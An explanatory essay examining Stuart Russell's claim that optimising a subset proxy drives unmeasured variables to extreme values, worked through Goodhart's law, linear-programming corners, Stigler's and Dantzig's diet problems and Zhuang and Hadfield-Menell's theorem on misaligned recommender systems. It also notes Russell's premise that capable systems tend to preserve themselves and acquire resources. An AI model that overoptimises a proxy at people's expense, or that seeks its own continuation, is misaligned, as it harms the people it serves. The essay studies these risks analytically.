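# Why hard optimisation pushes unmeasured variables to extreme values

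## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

Many arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence rest on a general claim about optimisation. A process that optimises hard for a few measured quantities will often drive unmeasured ones to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about some of these. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the claim its best-known form in 2014, but the underlying worry is far older than computers.

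A common illustration is a self-driving car that is told to reach the airport as fast as possible and whose software treats this as its whole task. The instruction sets no maximum speed or acceleration, and it doesn't mention traffic rules or the survival of the passengers and other people on the road. A human driver would consider all of this without being told. In ordinary traffic the omissions are easy to miss, because some of the omitted variables are correlated with a quick arrival (a car that arrives early has usually not crashed) and others hardly vary. The software's training data may include thousands of airport trips but none in which the driver killed the passengers. Problems arise when the search for a faster trip leads to driving unlike the trips people normally make.

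### The vocabulary

An optimiser is any process that searches for, or brings about, states that score well on an objective. The objective is the function that the optimiser maximises or minimises. The car's route and speed planner is an optimiser whose objective is travel time, and an institution pursuing a target can be an optimiser too. Whether today's AI systems are optimisers in a strong sense is disputed. A variable is one quantity that describes the state of the world or of a design, such as the travel time, the top speed, the hardest braking, the number of red lights run or the passengers' injuries. Some papers call it an "attribute" or "feature".

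An objective omits a variable if changing that variable, while holding the measured ones fixed, leaves the score the same. For example, an objective that takes only travel time as its input omits speed, even though speed affects travel time. Two trips of 31 minutes get the same score, whatever the speeds along the way.

True utility is how good a state is according to the people the optimiser is meant to serve. For the airport trip, it depends on time, but also on safety, legality and comfort. A proxy is an objective used in place of true utility. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives everyday examples: test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare, and citation counts for good research. People have a decent reason to use proxies, since true utility is often too complicated to measure.

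Travel time is what Neth calls a subset proxy, which depends on only some of the variables that true utility depends on. Russell's claim concerns proxies of this kind. A proxy can also fail by including all the right variables with the wrong weights, or by tracking something that nobody values but that tends to accompany what they do value.

The feasible set contains every state that the optimiser could bring about. For the car, this is every trip that the engine, tyres, fuel and roads allow. A variable's limits, or bounds, are the lowest and highest values it takes anywhere in that set. If the car can reach at most 220 km/h on its best stretch of road, the upper limit of its speed is 220 km/h. Often one variable can rise only if another falls. Tyres have a fixed amount of grip, so a car that uses most of it for cornering has little left for braking. A restriction like this, which links several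 variables, is called a coupling constraint.

Optimisation pressure is how strongly the process favours high-scoring states over those that would have occurred anyway. A planner that searches millions of combinations of route, speed and braking point applies far more of it than one that picks the quicker of two familiar routes.

### Russell's statement

In November 2014 the website Edge published *The Myth Of AI*, an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, with replies from other scientists. Lanier (2014) argued that the algorithms were useful and that the harm came from the quasi-religious mythology around them. He dismissed the fear of machines taking over as a distraction from the question of who controls dangerous hardware. Russell replied that the fear had a more sober basis than Lanier allowed.

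Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, where the objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. He likened this to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which someone gets exactly what they asked for. A rough description of a car trip might use fifty variables, while the objective depends on only one, so *n* is 50 and *k* is 1.

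The wording is more cautious than many retellings. Russell wrote "often", which is weaker than "always" or "in almost all cases", and he gave no frequency or proof. He also limited the claim to "unconstrained" variables. If an engineer fits a device that caps the car at 120 km/h, the objective still omits speed, but the search can no longer push it above that limit. Russell added that the solution "may" be undesirable if somebody cares about the unconstrained variable. In the same reply, he said that he did not need a proof of disaster, only a convincing argument that its possibility was more than infinitesimal.

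In that argument, the sentence about variables is meant to explain why even a small mismatch between a machine's objective and human values could be harmful. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* reprints it with the two premises Russell put before it. The first is that the utility function people give a machine may not match human values, which are at best very hard to pin down. The second is that a sufficiently capable system will tend to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task. Someone could accept both premises and still expect a machine with nearly the right objective to behave almost as intended.

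Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, returned to the subject without using *n* and *k*. He described a "standard model" of AI, in which people build machines to optimise a fixed, known objective, and argued that outside laboratories and board games there is very little chance of specifying such an objective completely and correctly. He also drew a much stronger conclusion than in 2014, that a highly competent machine and people who specify their preferences imperfectly are enough for catastrophe. The 2014 statement does not support that conclusion by itself, because "often" and "may" allow for many imperfect objectives that do no great harm.

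### Earlier and parallel versions

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. He didn't specify that his food should stay edible or his family alive, and in Russell's telling he starved. In this story, the request covers one variable and the loss falls on variables it left out.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, applied the same moral to machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also considered a machine that learns strategy from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what a country really wants, the machine may win on points by sacrificing the country's survival. Wiener attributed much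 of the danger to speed. If a machine acts faster than people can gather information, they cannot interfere once it is running, so he argued that they had better be sure its purpose is the one they desire and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener's other example, W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", fits Russell's claim less well. A man wishes on a talisman for £200, and the money arrives as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Nobody in the story maximises anything, since £200 is a modest sum and the talisman stops once it has delivered it. The story shows that a literal-minded agent can do terrible things in reaching an ordinary target. It gives no reason to think that trying harder makes matters worse, which is the distinctive part of Russell's claim and is illustrated by the bottle factory.

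Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2009 that human value is fragile, meaning that losing a single component could destroy nearly all of it. His example was boredom. A mind with almost every human value except the dislike of repetition might fill the future with one highly optimised experience, replayed without end. He later coined the term "edge instantiation" for a related problem, which is that for most objectives people might write down, the highest-scoring state lies at an edge of the space of possible solutions and looks bizarre to humans. Both claims are stronger than Russell's "often", because Yudkowsky thought that nearly any omission would lead to the first problem and nearly any simple objective to the second.

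### Goodhart's law

The claim is closely related to Goodhart's law, which is familiar to economists. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version is that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, noted that the term had spread so widely that its meaning had become unclear. They set out separate mechanisms, two of which bear on omitted variables, and gave a simple model for each mechanism.

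In their basic set-up, a regulator wants states with a high value of the goal *G* but can see only the proxy *M*. The regulator accepts a state only if *M* is at least some threshold *c*, so raising *c* means selecting harder.

The regressional variant arises when the proxy equals the goal plus random noise:

*M* = *G* + noise

A state with a very high *M* probably has both a high *G* and positive noise, so its *G* tends to fall short of its *M*. Suppose that *G* and the noise are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then states with *M* = 4 have an average *G* of 2, and states with *M* = 6 have an average *G* of 3. The gap between proxy and goal widens as selection gets stricter, and Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no choice of inexact measure avoids it. In this simple model, the regulator still benefits from selecting harder, because the average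 *G* keeps rising.

The extremal variant is more worrying. People learn how a proxy relates to a goal by observing ordinary states, and strong selection leads to states unlike any they observed. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two cases. In the first, the learned relationship may have been a simplification, as when someone fits a straight line to data that curve too slightly to notice within the observed range. In the second, the relationship itself may change beyond some point. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings no longer predict damage as they used to.

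In the car example, the extremal variant could arise as follows. On ordinary days, a 40-minute trip is more pleasant than a 50-minute one because the roads are clear. Someone who looked only at such days would conclude that shorter trips are better for the passengers all round. At 20 minutes the relationship has reversed, and each minute saved makes the trip less comfortable and then less safe. This is overoptimisation, which means optimising past the point where true utility starts to fall as the proxy score rises.

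Goodhart's law and Russell's claim overlap, but they describe different effects that can occur separately. The link between a proxy and a goal, which Goodhart's law is about, can break without any variable reaching a limit. Unmeasured variables, the subject of Russell's claim, could also reach extreme values without changing true utility.

### Three claims in one, and three meanings of "extreme"

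Russell's statement combines three claims that need separate support: that omitted variables move, that they reach their limits, and that the result is bad. In the car example, each can happen without the next. A planner that brakes late and corners hard makes its passengers less comfortable than a human driver would, so an omitted variable has moved. Their discomfort has not reached its limit, though. Needless swerving would make it worse, but the planner has no reason to swerve because that saves no time. If the planner switches off the air conditioning to free a little engine power, the power going to the air conditioning reaches its lower limit of zero, but on a mild day nobody minds. Neth makes the same point about a theorem that omitted variables all fall to their lowest values under certain conditions. This outcome is not always bad, because the proxy and true utility can sometimes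 be highest at the same point.

The word "extreme" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean at a limit of what is feasible, far outside the usual range, or terrible for people. In the driving example, too, a value can be extreme in one of these senses but not in another.

| Variable and its value | At a feasible limit? | Far outside the usual range? | Terrible for people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to the air conditioning: zero, on a mild day | Yes | No | No |
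| Sideways force in bends: twice what any taxi driver would use, with no injuries | No | Yes | No |
| Speed: 50 km/h, through a red light and into a pedestrian | No | No | Yes |
| Speed: the car's maximum, on a crowded road, ending in a fatal crash | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The pedestrian's case shows that a value can be ordinary and still be part of a disaster, because the harm also depends on the other variables (the red light, the person crossing). The first meaning is also informative only for quantities that come in degrees. If survival is either yes or no, every passenger is at a limit of that variable, including those who arrive safely, so "it went to its limit" is true of every trip.

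Russell did not specify which meaning of "extreme" he intended. The mathematical results mostly concern feasible limits, the extremal variant of Goodhart's law concerns unusual states, and the warnings about AI concern terrible ones. Showing that a variable reaches a feasible limit is not enough to show that the resulting state is terrible, so that conclusion needs further argument.

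## Why would an optimiser push variables it ignores to their limits?

An optimiser pushes a variable that its objective omits only if changing that variable affects something the objective measures. Some variables have no such effect. A car driving to the airport arrives at the same time whichever radio station it plays, so optimising for a faster trip doesn't favour any station, and the radio stays on the one it was already playing.

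### Indifference, small benefits and shared resources

Suppose an optimiser can set two variables, *x* and *y*, each anywhere between 0 and 10. Its objective is to make a single measured quantity, *q*, as large as possible. The objective doesn't include *y* itself, but *y* may still affect *q*.

Suppose first that *q* = *x* and that nothing links *x* and *y*. The optimiser sets *x* to 10, and every value of *y* then does equally well, so the final value of *y* depends on how the optimiser searches. If it starts with both variables at 0 and changes only what raises the score, it leaves *y* at 0. If it picks at random among the best states, *y* averages 5. So *y* may well end at a limit, even though optimising *q* doesn't push it there.

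But if *y* helps even slightly, the optimiser pushes it to its limit. Let *q* = *x* + 0.01*y*. The best state now has both variables at 10, because each extra unit of *y* raises *q* without lowering *x*. Similarly, closing the car's windows reduces drag, so a planner that minimises only travel time shuts them completely, even if this saves only half a second and the passengers would like some air.

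A variable can also end at a limit because it uses a resource that could otherwise improve the objective. Let *q* = *x* again, but with the coupling constraint *x* + *y* ≤ 10. Every unit of *y* now takes a unit away from *x*, so the best state has *x* at 10 and *y* at 0. The air conditioning ended at its limit for the same reason, because it drew on the same engine power as the wheels.

Many variables help a little but also use a resource. If *q* = *x* + 0.01*y* and *x* + *y* ≤ 10, moving one unit from *y* to *x* loses 0.01 and gains 1, so *y* ends at 0. It would still end at 0 if each unit of *y* added 0.99, but at 1.01, *y* would end at 10 and *x* at 0. When effects are linear, meaning that each extra unit has the same effect, where a variable ends depends only on the sign of its net effect.

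An optimiser can push a variable with a weak effect on the score as far as one with a strong effect, but only if it runs for long enough. Without the coupling constraint, the best possible score for *q* = *x* + 0.01*y* is 10.1. A state with *x* at 10 and *y* at 0 scores 10, so an optimiser that stops within 1% of the best score might never change *y*. If a search adjusts each variable at a speed proportional to its effect on the score, and both start from 0, *x* reaches its limit a hundred times sooner than *y*.

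Almost every variable in a physical system probably has some effect on the objective, since almost everything uses some energy, space, time or money. Even the radio draws a little current. This supports Russell's expectation that omitted variables will move, but the weakest effects change the result only if the optimiser pursues tiny gains.

### Why linear problems end at corners

Linear programming finds the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum, such as 3*x* + 2*y*, subject to limits on weighted sums of the same variables, such as *x* + *y* ≤ 10. The feasible set is the set of points that satisfy all the limits. With two variables and limits on both, it is a polygon. With more variables, it is a polyhedron, a flat-sided shape in more dimensions.

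*LP Formulation and Geometry*, a chapter of lecture notes, defines a corner of this shape, or "extreme point", as a feasible point that does not lie partway along a straight line between two other feasible points. The square in which *x* and *y* both run from 0 to 10 has four corners. *Week 2 Lecture Notes*, from an optimisation course at MIT, gives an exact theorem about corners for minimising a cost. If the feasible set has at least one point and contains no straight line that runs on for ever in both directions, then either the cost can fall without end or some corner achieves the lowest cost. When every variable has a lower and an upper limit, the cost cannot fall without end, so some corner is optimal.

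A linear score has no peaks or dips, so the optimiser can move from any feasible point to a corner without lowering the score. If the point isn't already a corner, then by definition the optimiser can move both ways along some straight line through it. The score either rises steadily in one direction or stays the same in both, so the optimiser can pick a direction in which it doesn't fall. It moves that way until a restriction stops it, then finds another line that keeps to the restrictions it has met, and repeats the process. Each stop removes a dimension of freedom, so the optimiser reaches a corner after at most as many stops as there are variables.

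For example, suppose an optimiser maximises *q* = *x* subject to *x* + *y* ≤ 10, starting at *x* = 3, *y* = 4. It can raise *x* by three units, to 6, without changing *y*. That uses up the slack in the shared resource, because 6 + 4 = 10. From then on it can raise *x* only by lowering *y*, and it continues until *x* is 10 and *y* is 0. Someone who had watched only the first three units of improvement would have had no warning that *y* would fall.

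### How many variables end at a limit?

The theorem also sets a minimum on the number of variables at their limits. Suppose there are *n* variables, each with a lower and an upper limit, and *m* coupling constraints. It takes *n* independent equations to fix *n* unknowns, so a corner is a point where at least *n* independent restrictions hold exactly. At most *m* of these can be coupling constraints, so at least *n* − *m* must be limits on single variables. No variable can be at both its limits at once, so at least *n* − *m* different variables are at a limit at any corner.

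With 100 variables and 3 coupling constraints, at least 97 variables are at a limit. Some of these may be variables that the objective measures, but if it measures only one, at least 96 of the 99 omitted variables are at a limit.

This result holds whatever the objective is and however much anyone cares about each variable. It becomes weaker as the number of coupling constraints grows, and with as many constraints as variables it no longer guarantees that any variable will be at a limit. In *Optimized Diet*, a textbook example, a restaurant owner adds carrots, cabbage and pickled cucumber to his dishes to meet minimums for vitamin A, vitamin C and fibre as cheaply as possible. There are three foods and three coupling constraints, so *n* − *m* is zero. The optimal corner has 9.5 g of carrot, 38 g of cabbage and 290 g of cucumber per dish, and none of the three is at a limit. The amount of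 cucumber is still absurd, because cucumber was leftover stock that the owner could hardly sell, so its price in the program was very low.

### The cheapest adequate diet

One of the earliest applications of these ideas was a much larger diet problem. In *The Cost of Subsistence* (1945), the economist George Stigler sought the minimum cost of the calories, protein, minerals and vitamins a person needs, considering 77 foods and nine nutrients. The variables were the quantities of each food, which could not be negative. Each nutrient gave one coupling constraint, because many foods contribute to the same total. The objective included only cost, not taste or variety.

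Stigler had no method for solving such a problem exactly, so he used trial and error to find a diet that cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices, or about 11 cents a day. It consisted of wheat flour (about a pound a day), dried navy beans (more than three-quarters of a pound a day), evaporated milk, cabbage and spinach. Stigler wrote that no one recommends such diets for anyone.

The exact answer came two years later, from the simplex method. George Dantzig, a mathematician who planned for the US Air Force, had devised the method, which solves linear programs by moving from corner to corner and improving the score as it goes. Dantzig (1990), in *The Diet Problem*, recalled that Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards chose Stigler's data for its first large test in 1947. Nine clerks with desk calculators took about 120 man-days to find the optimum, $39.69 a year, which was 24 cents less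 than Stigler's figure.

The optimal diet again had five foods, with beef liver in place of the evaporated milk. With 77 foods and nine nutrient constraints, at least 68 foods must be at zero at any corner, so the cheapest diet can't need more than nine foods. The optimal diet had 72 at zero. A corner in 77 variables needs 77 restrictions that hold exactly, and the absent foods supply only 72, so the diet must also have met at least five of the nutrient minimums exactly.

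The variables at their limits were the quantities of individual foods. Taste depends on all of those quantities together, so the theorem gives no reason to think that it fell to its lowest possible value. An adequate diet designed to taste as bad as possible would surely taste worse than cabbage and beans. A corner puts many of the underlying variables at a limit, but the things people care about are often combinations of those variables and may take almost any value.

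Sometimes such a combination does reach its limit. In *Least-cost diets to teach optimization and consumer behavior*, Wallingford and Masters (2025) started with a diet of only black beans and butternut squash that had to supply enough iron and vitamin A for a 30-year-old woman. The cheapest solution was 6.3 servings of beans and 0.94 servings of squash a day, for $2.75. It provided 878 kcal, although she needs 2,330. Energy was not part of the problem, and no mixture of the two foods that meets both minimums has less of it. This happened because beans supply more iron than squash both per dollar and per calorie, so the cheapest way to supply the iron was also the one with the least energy. When Wallingford and Masters added corn flour and required the right amount of energy, the optimum became 4.82 servings of corn, 1.14 of beans and 0.94 of squash, and the cost fell to $2.48 because corn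 is cheap.

Adding requirements also makes diets more varied. Wallingford and Masters note that early diet models, which often set only minimums for a few nutrients, chose few foods and in extreme quantities. Their full classroom model has 21 lower bounds and 16 upper bounds on 22 nutrients, plus an energy requirement, and produces a set of familiar foods. A nutrient can't be at its minimum and its maximum at once, so at most 23 of these restrictions can hold exactly, one for each nutrient and one for energy, and the cheapest diet can contain up to 23 foods. *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (INFORMS, 2000) describes a least-cost diet of twelve foods for a woman aged 25 to 50, including 0.00724 ounces of beef liver a day, or about a fifth of a gram.

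Adding more nutrients doesn't necessarily make a diet enjoyable, though, so a modeller may also add requirements for taste. Foytik's *The Economy Diet* applied linear programming to nutritional standards and selected palatability requirements, and reported that the resulting diets could still cost much less than the usual low-cost food plans.

### Dantzig's own diet

In the early 1950s Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to let a linear program choose his meals. By then he worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and had access to an IBM 701 computer. He limited himself to less than 1,500 calories a day and entered data on more than 500 foods. Because dieting makes people hungry, he chose to maximise the feeling of fullness. He couldn't measure fullness, so he used the weight of the food minus the weight of its water.

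The first menu was a little odd but conceivable, apart from 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's data source had listed vinegar as a water-free weak acid, so the program treated all of its weight as filling. This was an error in the data rather than an omission, so he decided that vinegar wasn't a food. *Optimized Diet* retells the story with only "several liters".

The next day's menu had 200 bouillon cubes, this time because the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt. Nobody had needed to write one down while people were choosing the food. Dantzig mixed four cubes in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out because it was pure brine. When he asked his doctor why there was no limit, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much salt.

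Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day, which he described as the origin of upper bounds on variables in linear programming. The program's next solution included two pounds of bran a day. When he capped bran, the new solution was almost the same menu with two pounds of blackstrap molasses instead, apparently because the two foods had similar nutrients. After each cap, the next-best menu was still absurd. His wife Anne lost patience and put him on her own diet, using some ideas from the menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

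Dantzig wrote this anecdote down almost forty years later, but it fits the mathematics well. A linear program with hundreds of foods and few constraints will leave out nearly all of them, and it will use enormous amounts of whichever foods score best unless a constraint stops it.

### Full throttle and full brakes

A similar pattern appears when the optimiser adjusts a setting continuously over time. Engineers call it bang-bang control, because the setting jumps between its two extremes. Suppose a car must travel 300 m between two traffic lights, starting and ending at rest, and can speed up or slow down by at most 3 metres per second every second. The quickest trip accelerates as hard as possible for 10 seconds and then brakes as hard as possible for 10 seconds, reaching 108 km/h in the middle. At half the acceleration and braking, the trip would take about 28 seconds instead of 20. *Time-optimal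 linear problems* states the general result that, for this kind of problem, the fastest control takes only its lowest and highest values, with at most one switch between them. The pattern can also appear outside engineering. In a fishing model in *Variational Methods & Optimal Control*, where profit is linear in the catch, the best harvest rate at any moment is either zero or the maximum. *Time-optimal control* points out an exception. If the quantity that determines which way to switch stays at zero for a while, the optimiser is again indifferent, and this argument no longer settles which value the control should take during that time. One variable can also be at a limit throughout while another isn't. In the traffic-light example, the acceleration is always at an extreme, but the speed passes through every value between 0 and 108 km/h.

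### Does the corner theorem make Russell's claim certain?

Russell wrote only that an optimiser will "often" set the remaining variables to extreme values. *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a stronger claim. It quotes Russell's sentence in a footnote and adds that, by the fundamental theorem of linear programming, this is "certain" when the function is linear and the region is a convex polygon (one with no dents). It also claims that something similar tends to hold more generally in practice, because many optimisation problems resemble this one.

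The theorem guarantees only that at least one best solution is a corner, if a best solution exists. Other solutions can be equally good, and this is especially likely when the objective omits variables. In the simplest case above, with *q* = *x* and no coupling, every point with *x* = 10 is optimal, but only the points with *y* = 0 and *y* = 10 are corners. *Week 2 Lecture Notes* uses a more extreme example in a proof, where the objective gives every variable a weight of zero, so every feasible point is optimal.

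When several points tie for the optimum, the result depends on the method. The simplex method moves between corners of the region, so it returns a corner even if many other points are just as good. Interior-point methods, which approach the optimum through the inside of the region, usually end near the middle of the tied points. Two programs could both find an optimal solution to the same problem, but one would put the omitted variable at a limit while the other left it at 5.

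Coupling constraints remove some ties but not all of them. Suppose *x* can't go above 8 and *x* + *y* ≤ 10. The optimiser raises *x* to 8, and *y* can then take any value from 0 to 2 without affecting the objective. The coupling rules out higher values of *y* but doesn't force it to its lower limit.

Even a unique optimum at a corner may leave some variables short of their limits, as the restaurant's carrots, cabbage and cucumber did. The theorem is also irrelevant to whether the result is undesirable, which is the last part of Russell's sentence.

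Yudkowsky and Soares could reasonably reply that the slightest change to the objective breaks an exact tie. If *q* = *x* + *ay* and *x* + *y* ≤ 10, for example, there is a tie only when *a* is exactly 1. If every variable in the real world has some effect on the objective, however small, ties will almost never occur, and a perfect optimiser will end at a single corner. With many variables and few coupling constraints, most of the omitted variables will then be at a limit. So the claim is close to certain for a perfect optimiser in a linear world where everything is connected. But the connections are an additional assumption about the world, and an optimiser that stops slightly short of the optimum may leave weakly connected variables alone.

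The supplement's main text also argues that a superintelligent AI would have so many new options that it would constantly be in situations unlike those of its training. It compares this with modern food, almost all of which would have been extreme by our ancestors' standards. This argument is about unusual states, while the theorem deals only with feasible limits, but those limits depend on what the optimiser can do. If *x* can reach 1,000 instead of 10, a solution at a corner is much further from anything people have seen.

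### What changes when effects aren't linear

Few real effects are linear, though assuming they are is a useful simplification. The second hour of sleep does more for a tired driver than the tenth. Diminishing returns like these, where each extra unit adds less than the one before, can keep an omitted variable away from both limits.

Suppose that *x* and *y* share a budget of 10 as before, and that *q* = *x* + 2√*y*. The first small amounts of *y* add more to the score than the same amounts of *x*, so the optimiser gives up *x* for *y* until *y* reaches 1, where the two add equally. The best score is therefore 11, with *x* at 9 and *y* at 1. Putting everything into *x* would score 10, and putting everything into *y* would score about 6.3. If the effect of *y* were twice as large, at 4√*y*, the best value of *y* would be 4. The size of an effect now influences where the variable ends, which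 it never did in the linear case.

In many well-designed machines, a variable that the objective omits still works best at a moderate value. A racing car's rear wing presses the tyres onto the road, which lets the car take bends faster but slows it on the straights. A team that cares only about lap time will usually choose a moderate wing angle, because an angle that is too steep or too shallow makes the lap slower. Even a very hard search would choose a moderate angle, although the objective doesn't include it.

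Diminishing returns don't always have this result. If *q* = *x* + √*y* and the two variables don't share a resource, each extra unit of *y* still adds something, so *y* goes to 10. Diminishing returns also don't keep a variable from its lower limit if it contributes nothing. Let *q* = √*x* and *x* + *y* ≤ 10. Each extra unit of *x* adds less than the last, but *y* adds nothing, so the optimum is again *x* at 10 and *y* at 0. An omitted variable can therefore hit its lower limit without any linear effects, provided it adds nothing to the objective and uses a resource that would always increase the objective if used elsewhere. This is probably the most robust argument for Russell's claim, and it doesn't need the theorem.

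Increasing returns, by contrast, make extremes more likely. If *q* = *x*² + *y*² and the two variables share a budget of 10, an even split scores 50 and putting everything into either variable scores 100, so the best states are corners even though the score is not linear.

### Cubes and balls

The shape of the feasible set matters as much as the objective. Imagine 100 variables that can each range from −1 to 1. If they can vary independently, the feasible set is a cube in 100 dimensions. If instead the sum of their squares can't exceed 1, it is a ball. Each variable has the same limits in both shapes, but in the ball, moving one variable away from 0 reduces how far the others can move.

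Suppose the objective is the sum of all 100 variables. In the cube, the optimiser sets every variable to 1 and scores 100. In the ball, setting a single variable to 1 would use the entire allowance and score only 1. The optimiser does better by spreading the allowance evenly. If two variables had different values, replacing both with their average would leave the sum unchanged and reduce the sum of squares, which would free some of the allowance to raise them both. All 100 variables must therefore be equal at the optimum. Since 100 × 0.1² = 1, each is 0.1, a tenth of its upper limit, and the score is 10.

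Suppose the objective measures only the first of the 100 variables. In the ball, the optimiser sets that variable to 1. This uses the whole allowance, so every other variable must be 0, the middle of its range. In the cube, the optimiser also sets the first variable to 1, but the others can take any value in their range.

| What the objective measures | Best state in the cube | Best state in the ball |
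|---|---|---|
| All 100 variables, weighted equally | Every variable at 1 | Every variable at 0.1 |
| Only the first variable | The first at 1, the other 99 anywhere | The first at 1, the other 99 at 0 |

Neither shape pushes the omitted variables to their limits. In the cube, nothing connects them to the objective. In the ball, they share an allowance with the measured variables, which pushes them to the centre because moving away from 0 in either direction uses some of it. With the budget *x* + *y* ≤ 10, lowering *y* always used less of the budget, so the value that used the least was at the end of its range. An omitted variable tends towards the value that uses the least of the shared allowance, which may lie anywhere in its range.

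The technical term "extreme point" can be misleading. *LP Formulation and Geometry* points out that every point on the rim of a disk, which is a ball in two dimensions, is an extreme point because it is not a mixture of two other points in the disk. So the best state for a linear objective on a disk is always an extreme point, even when both of its variables have moderate values.

Real problems combine these shapes. A car's throttle and steering have separate mechanical limits, so that part of the feasible set resembles a cube. Money and engine power are budgets shared between uses, so an optimiser usually spends none of them on an item its objective omits. The cost of running equipment often rises with distance from a resting state, which is closer to the ball.

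The centre of a ball is only the point that costs the least, and it can be unsafe if people need something else. Heating and cooling a building both cost money, and the cost rises with the gap between indoor and outdoor temperatures. An optimiser that minimised only a hospital's energy bill would therefore let the wards drift to the outdoor temperature. On a 40 °C afternoon, that could kill frail patients, even though 40 °C is well within the range the equipment could produce, since the heating could make the wards hotter still.

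## When does this make the whole outcome worse?

When an omitted variable falls to its lower limit, whether people lose overall depends on how much they cared about it and how much they gained in exchange. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled this exchange mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* and looked for conditions under which people are bound to lose.

### A model with one budget

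In the model, a state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, one for each variable that people care about. True utility, *U*, rises whenever one variable rises and the others stay the same, so something people dislike, such as noise, has to enter with its sign reversed, as quiet. The proxy, *P*, depends on only *J* of the *L* variables and rises in each of them. *L* and *J* correspond roughly to Russell's *n* and *k*, except that his *n* variables could include some that nobody cares about. All the proxies in the model are subset proxies, whereas *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that depend on every variable but trade them off at the wrong rates.

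Because of physical limits, a state is feasible only if every variable is at or above its own lower bound and the state's cost, given by a function *C*, is zero or less. You can think of *C* as the resources a state uses minus the resources available, so a state with *C* = −3 has three units to spare. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that *C* rises in every variable, which means that more of any good thing uses up more of the same budget.

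The optimiser changes the world gradually, passes only through feasible states, and eventually brings the proxy score as close as possible to the highest feasible score. The model places no other restrictions on the optimiser's route.

### Theorem 1: every omitted variable ends at its lower bound

By Theorem 1, if the state converges to a single point, *z*, then every omitted variable is at its lower bound in *z*.

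The proof starts by supposing the opposite, that some omitted variable *k* is still above its bound in *z*. Lower *k* by an amount *ε* that is small enough to keep it above the bound. Because *C* rises in every variable, it falls when *k* falls, so the new state has some budget to spare. The proxy score is the same as before, since it doesn't depend on *k*. Now raise a measured variable *j* by an amount *δ*. The model also assumes that *C* is continuous, which means that it has no sudden jumps, so a small enough *δ* uses no more than the spare budget. Call the resulting state *z′*. It satisfies

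*C*(*z′*) ≤ 0 and *P*(*z′*) > *P*(*z*)

so it is feasible and has a higher proxy score than *z*. But the process was approaching the highest feasible score, so no feasible state can beat *z*. This is a contradiction, and *k* must have been at its lower bound after all.

As in the earlier case of *q* = √*x*, the argument works even if the effects aren't linear. Unlike the corner theorem, it also covers every omitted variable and gives the direction each one moves.

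This conclusion can fail if the state does not converge, though. Suppose the proxy is *x*, which has no upper bound, and the only coupling constraint is *y* ≤ 1 + e⁻ˣ. Raising *x* tightens the limit on *y*, as the model requires, but the limit never drops below 1. The optimiser can keep raising *x* while *y* stays at 1, so the state never converges and *y* need not reach its lower bound of 0.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say the result of their theorem is "not surprising, and may not even be suboptimal". An example from Neth shows how the outcome can be ideal. True utility is *x* + 2*y*, the proxy is *y* alone, neither variable can go below 0, and *x* + *y* can't exceed 5. The optimiser puts the whole budget into *y*, leaving *x* at 0 and *y* at 5. True utility is then 10, the highest feasible value, because each unit of budget adds twice as much utility in *y* as in *x*.

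### A feed that improves and then gets worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the harmful case with a system that ranks content for users. Its designers care about four variables: advertising revenue, engagement quality (such as meaningful interactions), content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100, which represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers use revenue plus engagement quality as their proxy.

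The square of a variable increases with the variable only when the variable isn't negative, so the example fits the model only if the lower bounds are 0 or higher. With all four set to 0, the feasible set is the part of a ball in which no variable is negative. An omitted variable's square is still smallest at 0, but 0 is now the bottom of the variable's range instead of the middle.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine that the system starts with a chronological or random ranking, which is good for diversity and well-being. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7, which uses the whole budget (1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100). The table follows one route from there to the highest proxy score.

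| Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.40 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 6.5 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early steps benefit people overall. Lowering well-being from 7 to 6 frees 13 units of budget, and raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses only 3 of them. Near the end, each step leaves people worse off, because lowering well-being from 1 to 0 frees only 1 unit, while raising revenue from 7 to 8 would take 15. The optimiser still continues, because even a tiny gain in revenue raises its score and well-being doesn't count towards it.

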